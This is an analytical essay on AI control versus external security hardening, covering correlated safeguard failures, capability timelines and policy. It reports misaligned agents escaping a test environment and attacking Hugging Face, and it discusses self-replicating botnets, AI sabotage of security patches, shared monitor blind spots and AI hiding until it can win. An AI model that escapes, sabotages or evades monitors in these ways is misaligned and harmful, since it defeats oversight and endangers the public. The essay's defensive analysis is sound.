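*AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, an essay its author calls mostly a guess, makes a different objection, which is that control may prevent the limited damage that would persuade people to take the danger seriously. Governments, companies and the public already resist a takeover by any single agent, so without control they would probably still stop many of the misaligned AIs it would have caught, though they would suffer some damage. If a developer stops the same AI before it does damage, the developer can announce that its safety systems worked and carry on. The essay compares control to a dam that holds back small floods but not large ones. People feel safe enough to build houses by the river, and a large flood then does more harm than it would have without the dam.

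Hardening is open to the same objection, since a well-defended company also prevents small disasters.

A commenter on the essay answered that most of the dangerous things an AI could do inside a developer would never become visible warnings, because nobody else would notice research sabotage or a rogue internal deployment that the developer had missed. He also doubted that an AI would escape and cause obvious damage before it had a good chance of winning, since staying hidden would be a better strategy. On this view, weaker control would mostly lead to more undetected failures. Another commenter said it seemed naively evil to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. The author replied that he was not asking anyone to create warnings deliberately.

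The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. It was a public failure well short of a catastrophe, which the commenter had not expected before it was too late. It also got a much stronger reaction than the earlier alarms inside OpenAI, after which testing continued. The Indian Express reports that by September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all calling for slower development of powerful AI. But the agents were not hiding from the world as a patient, power-seeking AI would, so the incident is weak evidence about whether that kind of AI would give a warning.

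The incident also suggests a way to keep the warnings without accepting the damage. Hugging Face detected the intruder largely with its own AI-based defenses, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, and then told the public. Detection by the target limits the harm and produces a warning that the AI's developer cannot suppress. Developers could also let independent investigators examine attempts caught internally. OpenAI has announced a system for disclosing such incidents, but it still chooses what to disclose.

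### When both layers fail together

Multiplying $E$ by $S$ is misleading if $S$ is the average AI's chance of success. The AIs that escape are likely to be the more capable ones. Suppose half of misaligned AIs are weak, with a 2% chance of escaping and a 20% chance of success outside, and half are strong, with chances of 18% and 80%. The averages are still 10% and 50%. But the chance of an escape followed by a catastrophe is

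$$0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.18 \times 0.80 = 7.4\%$$

With the 2% inside risk, the total is 9.4% instead of 7%. An AI that has escaped has already beaten one set of defenses, which is evidence that it can beat others.

Shared weaknesses have a similar effect. If a developer and a cloud company run the same program, an AI that finds a flaw in it can use that flaw to escape from the developer and break into the cloud company. They may also use the same AI model to look for suspicious activity, and whatever the model misses at the developer, it will probably miss at the cloud company too.

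*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much it can matter whether safeguards fail independently. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques' weaknesses overlap. They did not assess control or hardening, but their advice applies there too. A safeguard that fails for different reasons from the rest can be more useful than a more reliable one that shares their weaknesses. For example, a phone call to confirm a change of bank details is a crude check, but it does not depend on an AI monitor.

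Controlled AI could do a lot of defensive work, including finding and repairing flaws, so good control inside developers can also contribute to hardening outside them. But AI-written patches raise the same problem, because a misaligned model could deliberately leave a flaw in the repaired program, which is one of the routes on Anthropic's list. Ordinary testing may catch an accidental mistake, but a hostile model would choose a flaw that the tests were likely to miss. Somebody other than the model that wrote the patch therefore has to check it.

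A second copy of a model is a poor checker of the first copy's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote the same program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Copies of one AI model are much more alike than those programmers were. Using another company's model may also help less than it seems, because research cited in the paper found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Human reviewers and automated proofs of a program's properties are slower, but they are less likely to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the program.

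### Who pays and who can require it

Control measures slow a developer's work and require extra computing power and staff to review what its agents do. Dung and Mai call these burdens a safety tax, and count unwillingness to accept it as a weakness that many safety techniques share. A company that skips control can move faster than its competitors, while most of the people it endangers have no say in the decision. The Cloud Security Alliance extends this point to every business that runs agents with passwords and network access, because the agents' mistakes can affect suppliers and strangers who never agreed to the risk. Such businesses need some control measures of their own.

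The cost of hardening falls on a very large number of organizations, but they benefit from it even if no AI ever escapes. For example, a hospital that installs patches quickly is safer from human criminals. This makes hardening less vulnerable to a race between AI developers. But the hospital has little reason to pay for the protection its patched servers give everyone else, so it will probably spend less than would be best for society.

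Control is easier to require by law than hardening because a government could start with a handful of large developers. But *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a May 2026 newsletter article, reported that no US federal framework required companies to submit to independent assessment of the risks from their internal agents. A law would also not reach developers in other countries. Hardening has to go through many separate regulators, such as the British payments regulator that acted on fraud refunds, but a country can protect its own banks and hospitals without the cooperation of the country where the AI was built.

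Making developers pay for the damage their agents cause would connect the two layers. The Indian Express describes a proposal by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to hold companies responsible even for unintended harm, including harm from internal tests. They argue that liability for breaking basic safety rules would give companies a reason to invest in control. In the same article, the lawyer Petra Molnar warns that companies describe AI as autonomous or as a mere tool, whichever shifts the blame away from them. Victims would also have to prove whose AI had attacked them. That was possible after the July incident because the agents were still on OpenAI's computers, but it would be much harder with an escaped copy that had changed its weights and paid for its servers with stolen money.

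## How long the defenses hold as AI improves

Governments can take years to change payment rules or make cloud companies check their customers, while AI developers release better models every few months. Whether the defenses are ready in time depends partly on how long the most capable misaligned AI stays near human level. If it stays there for several years, defenders can learn from real attacks and fix what failed, but if it passes through that range within weeks, only the defenses already in place will help.

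### The dispute over the window

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, expects AI to pass quickly through the human range, including the level of the best scientists. MIRI's *The Problem* cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that connecting ten times as many GPUs is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times the computing power. AI that helps to design its successors could speed up progress further.

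Online critics of the essay thought Go was an unusually favorable example. Go programs could play reasonably well by about 2009, roughly eight years before they were far better than any human. Chess programs took about 40 years to cover the same range. A defender of the essay conceded that some of its wording was exaggerated, and suggested that people usually can no longer compete with AI after a handful of years. That would be a fairly long window for hardening.

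The critics cared about the timing because the danger would be much more obvious if AIs as good as people at programming and computer security had existed for several years before stronger AI arrived. By then, researchers could also have studied misalignment in those systems and used them to work on safety and on defenses against stronger AI. One critic estimated that a three-year gap would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

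Another defender of MIRI's view compared this to raising a dragon in a city. People can get experience with the baby dragon, but they have none with an adult that can defeat their army. This is a stronger objection to relying on alignment research than to hardening, because a model that behaves well while it is weak may not do so once it is powerful, while security flaws that have been fixed stay fixed. But a much stronger AI could find other flaws that nobody knew to fix.

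### Defenders with similar tools

A short window would matter less if defenders improved as fast as attackers. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are. He argues that a world able to cure aging by 2029 could also protect its computers much better.

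Buterin accepts that, in the short term, an attacker who alone has a superhuman tool for finding software flaws would find many. Once software makers have similar tools, they can check every new version before releasing it, which leaves the attacker little to find. He expects some flaws to remain because programmers misunderstand what people want, and because companies will not spend much on securing unimportant software. He thinks neither problem has to affect the systems that keep people alive.

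He makes a similar argument about deception. A person dealing with a very persuasive AI could use their own, slightly weaker AI to check its claims. It might be enough for politicians, civil servants and key company staff to do this, even if most people did not.

One reply to Buterin was that in *AI 2027* the best AIs are all working together, so they would also write the defensive software and could leave it broken. His argument therefore depends on several independent developers staying close to the frontier. Buterin largely agrees, so he worries about policies that would put one company or country far ahead, including some restrictions on open-weight models.

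Buterin's argument fits the early period better than the later part of the scenario, since several companies now have models of similar strength. But after a software maker finds a flaw, its users still have to install the patch, and Verizon's latest figures show that this takes longer than it used to. Buterin also says that many of the defenses he proposes would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today.

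### What "human-level" leaves out

Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that a large enough population of human-level AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone, even if no copy were smarter than one skilled person. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

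An escaped population would have much less compute. By the rough estimate given earlier, 160 GPUs could run 300 agents based on a 10-terabyte model. At the same ratio, 10,000 H100s, the level METR's researchers disagreed about, would run about 19,000 agents. Karnofsky's figure is more than 10,000 times larger. His argument fits AI that companies have deployed in huge numbers much better than it fits escaped copies that have to pay for their own compute.

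Even a few hundred agents would be worrying. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so 300 agents would supply the hours of about 1,260 people working 40 hours each. RAND's highest security level is designed for an attack by a thousand people. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' strength, because a spy agency has varied specialists and legal protection, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

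Speed would give AI agents a larger advantage in some kinds of work than in others. At 50 tokens a second, each agent would produce over 2,000 words a minute, so it could read code or write fraudulent messages much faster than a person. But it could not shorten a bank's 72-hour hold on a payment or send a large file faster over a slow connection.

Copies may also cooperate more easily than criminals do. Some of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group, which few gang members would do for strangers. But those agents were working on similar tests, and copies with different tasks might have less reason to help one another.

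The term "human-level" is also misleading because AI skills are so uneven. MIRI expects AIs that are still weak overall to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and current models fit this description. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert 20 hours, while Claude Opus 4.7 could not make any money in four days. An AI that has to do everything itself is limited by its weakest skill, but one with human helpers or many possible targets can rely on its strongest. The period when defenses hold may therefore end much earlier for software security than for fraud or running a business.

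### Converting hardening into time

METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR expresses this length as the time a skilled person would need. Suppose the horizon doubles every $T$ months, and hardening makes the easiest successful attack take a skilled person $k$ times as long. Models then become able to carry out that attack later by

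$$\Delta t = T \times \log_2 k$$

If hardening makes the attack take four times as long, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, models need two more doublings, so defenders gain eight months.

| Increase in attack length ($k$) | Time gained if $T$ is 4 months | Time gained if $T$ is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 14 months |
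| 8 times | 12 months | 21 months |
| 64 times | 24 months | 42 months |

The formula assumes that progress continues at a steady rate and that $k$ describes the easiest route still open to the attacker. Suppose the easiest route into a company would take an expert 5 hours and the next easiest would take 10. Closing the first route only doubles the length of the attack, which adds four months of protection at the faster rate. To make the attack four times as long, the company has to make both routes take at least 20 hours.

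The company also has to finish the upgrade early enough. If models can already carry out the old attack when the company starts, and the upgrade takes five months, only three of the eight months remain. If it takes eight months, the company gains nothing. The upgrade also would not remove intruders who got in before it was finished.

METR's 50% horizon is only a rough guide to when an attack becomes likely. An attacker that can try ten similar targets has an even chance of getting into at least one if its chance at each is only about 7%. But an agent that has to stay hidden for months may need to be right nearly every time. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and nobody is trying to catch the model while it works. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview completed is longer than that.

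The time gained depends on how quickly the horizon grows, so an error in the growth rate changes the answer directly, but an error in the horizon itself does not necessarily change it. If an attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of task length to the horizon, the time gained is the same whether the attacker needs a 7% or a 50% chance.

Some defenses do not fit the formula because they do not rely on difficulty. A cap on outgoing data slows a highly skilled thief as much as a mediocre one, provided the thief cannot disable it. Confirming new bank details by phone has the same advantage. These measures may stay useful longer than ones that only make an attacker search harder, although a stronger AI would be more likely to find a way around them.

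### How fast each side moves

The doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete alone has probably shortened. In July 2025 Buterin cited about seven months. AISI's December 2025 review gave about eight months for cyber tasks. In May 2026 AISI found that the newest models were ahead of the trend in its cyber tests, and it gave a doubling time of 4.2 months on a stricter version of METR's measure that requires success 80% of the time. Gains on particular skills can be faster still. In Palisade's self-replication tests, one Anthropic model scored 6% and another, released about nine months later, scored 81%.

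The strongest models usually belong to companies that can monitor them and restrict access. Open-weight models lag behind by about four months in general, according to Epoch AI, and by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to AISI. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, an open-weight model four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the best closed model can, and one seven months behind can handle tasks a bit less than a third as long.

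This lag gives defenders some warning, because they can use the best closed models to find out what open-weight models will probably be able to attack a few months later. Four months is long enough for organizations that take the median 43 days to apply a patch, but not for the slowest ones. It is much too short for most changes to laws and payment systems.

Two examples show how slowly institutions have moved. The British consumer group Which? made a formal complaint in September 2016 about banks' treatment of people tricked into sending money to criminals, and mandatory refunds began eight years later. President Trump ordered identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2021, and the resulting rule had still not taken effect in November 2026.

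Security fixes are also slow to reach cheap devices because many owners never update them. In 2016, the Mirai botnet hijacked routers and internet-connected cameras and temporarily cut off many users from Amazon, PayPal and Twitter, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. By 2025, criminals had assembled more than 1.8 million Android devices into a botnet called Kimwolf, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

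| Change | Time taken | Four-month doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Fully patching a flaw, at the median | 43 days | 0.4 |
| Fixing half of weak passwords and faulty permissions | Nearly 8 months | 2 |
| Identity checks for foreign users of American cloud companies | Almost 6 years so far | More than 17 |
| Refunds for British fraud victims | 8 years | 24 |
| Securing cheap connected devices after Mirai | At least 9 years | 27 or more |

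AI is unlikely to improve at a constant rate through 24 doublings, so the lower rows are useful only for comparing speeds. Institutions can also move faster in an emergency. But a country that starts writing an identity rule only when a dangerous model appears will almost certainly finish too late to affect that model.

### Small models on cheap devices

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether AI could spread across smart-home devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with at most 30 billion parameters (the numbers in their weights) could already do many of the separate tasks in replication, but could not yet complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic projected that models of this size would reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past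 rate.

The researchers also tested whether weak hardware could run a useful model. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes the research, reports that they connected 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each and ran Google's Gemma model across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

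In another test, the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 broke into all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials and set up a much smaller model, Llama, on each. None of the other open-weight models tested completed the whole cycle. GLM-5.2 worked from its own server and did not copy itself, because a TV box could not hold a model of its size. The experiment therefore shows a large model distributing small ones, which is easier than a small model spreading unaided. The researchers had left network ports unlocked, which made breaking in trivial, and they called the result an upper bound on real-world success.

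Kimwolf, one of the largest known botnets, shows roughly how much computing power such a population might get. If all 1.8 million devices were like Anthropic's TV boxes, they could run 120,000 groups of 15. Together, the groups would produce about 47,000 tokens a second, as much as roughly 940 agents running at 50 tokens a second. A modest datacenter could produce as much, and the botnet's output would come from a small, slow model. Sending data between homes instead of across a laboratory network would slow the model further.

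Anthropic expects a population like this to double over a period of days. Starting from one group of 15 boxes, it would need about 17 doublings to reach the size of Kimwolf. That would take about seven weeks if each doubling took three days, or four months if each took a week, provided it never ran short of vulnerable devices and nobody removed any. A bank's security team might notice an intruder that spent days installing itself, but few people monitor their television's activity.

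A botnet also does not need much intelligence to cause damage. Mirai overwhelmed its targets with meaningless traffic. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech researcher who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that its makers had to adapt their software for each new kind of chip. He thinks AI could do that work and make botnets cheaper, though he was not persuaded that Anthropic had demonstrated this. Ciaran Martin, who used to lead Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more dismissive. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that he found a technical paper interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration" in it.

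### Amodei's warning about the internet

These experiments followed a much broader warning from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He presented this as a worry about what a swarm could do if it were as misaligned as the July agents but more capable, not as a prediction that the takeover will happen.

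Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. If the first point is right, the doubling time may already be shorter than four months. The incident is good evidence that misaligned agents can cooperate, but taking over the internet is a much larger task than breaking into one company.

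Many security experts doubted that anyone could take over the whole internet. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, pointed out that the internet consists of many networks whose equipment comes from different makers and runs different operating systems, so there is no single system to compromise. Agents that can adapt to each machine weaken this protection, and so does many networks' reliance on the same few suppliers. In 2024, one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026).

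Compute is a more serious obstacle. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, says that a company can cut off agents running on its commercial model, while agents running on an open-weight model have to find their own compute. Lee calls this a leash that ordinary botnets never had. Agents could get around this limit by hijacking datacenter chips. Anthropic's October post raised that possibility, but its experiments did not demonstrate it.

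Critics also disagreed with Amodei's reading of the July attack. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, attributed the attack to negligence by OpenAI, and Misra called the test environment's security extremely lax. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack. But OpenAI's mistakes explain only how the agents got out of the test environment, and Hugging Face was responsible for its own defenses. A less careful developer could make the same mistakes with a stronger model.

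Amodei also has a commercial interest in how governments respond. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slowed everyone down could help preserve its lead. This is a good reason to want independent evidence, though it does not show that the warning is wrong.

A takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 seems unlikely on the public evidence, mostly because it would take so much compute, and Amodei did not explain how a swarm would get it. A large botnet that defenders could not fully remove is much more plausible. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack could be a disaster without reaching the whole internet. Defenders therefore have good reason to prepare for 2027 even if they reject the literal warning.

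Amodei's own remedy is to slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation in November, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Slower progress would make hardening more valuable. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, making attacks four times as long would gain defenders sixteen months instead of eight. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. With a four-month doubling time, defenders would have to make the easiest attack 64 times as long to gain two years by hardening alone.

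### What remains after the window closes

Extra time helps only if people use it. In eight months, alignment researchers could study models that had already misbehaved, and governments could finish rules they had started. Society gains this time only against attacks that outside defenses can stop, not against sabotage inside a developer.

Weaker AI systems will also remain in use after stronger ones appear, because old open-weight models are cheap to run, and criminals will run some of them. Anthropic's researchers expect some agents to be running outside human control. According to Cybernews, they recommend hardening systems against self-replicating AI and preparing for a world in which it never entirely goes away. A defense that no longer stops the best AI could still stop most weaker systems, and a security team with fewer routine break-ins would have more time for the unusual ones.

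Buterin suggests that imperfect defenses might deter even a very capable AI. An AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose by attempting an attack with a high chance of at least partly failing. The argument depends on the AI having something to lose and judging its chances correctly. An agent trying to finish a task before its run ends would have much less reason to hold back.

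The reduction in ordinary crime is the benefit that depends least on any theory about AI. For example, the British refund rule would have roughly paid for itself even if it caused only three-quarters of the fall in fraud that followed it. Measures meant only to stop rogue AI, such as decoy computers designed to attract AI agents, need a stronger argument because they have fewer other benefits.

Hardening could still do harm if it made people overconfident. MIRI holds that the default result of building superintelligence is human extinction unless governments halt its development. One of the essay's defenders worried that people who plan to make good use of a window are too sure of what it will look like and so play down the danger. A government might run an exercise in which its banks and power companies resist this year's best model, and conclude that it can safely allow a much stronger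 one. If fourfold hardening gained eight months but led the government to abandon a slowdown that would have gained two years, the government would have been better off without the exercise.

Governments can reduce this risk by recording which model each defense was tested against and repeating the test when a stronger one appears. The loss of effort from other safety work is probably smaller, since most of the people who would install patches or check bank customers would never have become alignment researchers. Legislators and AI security experts are scarcer, and if they spend a year on identity checks for cloud customers, they may not get to the rules for AI developers that year.
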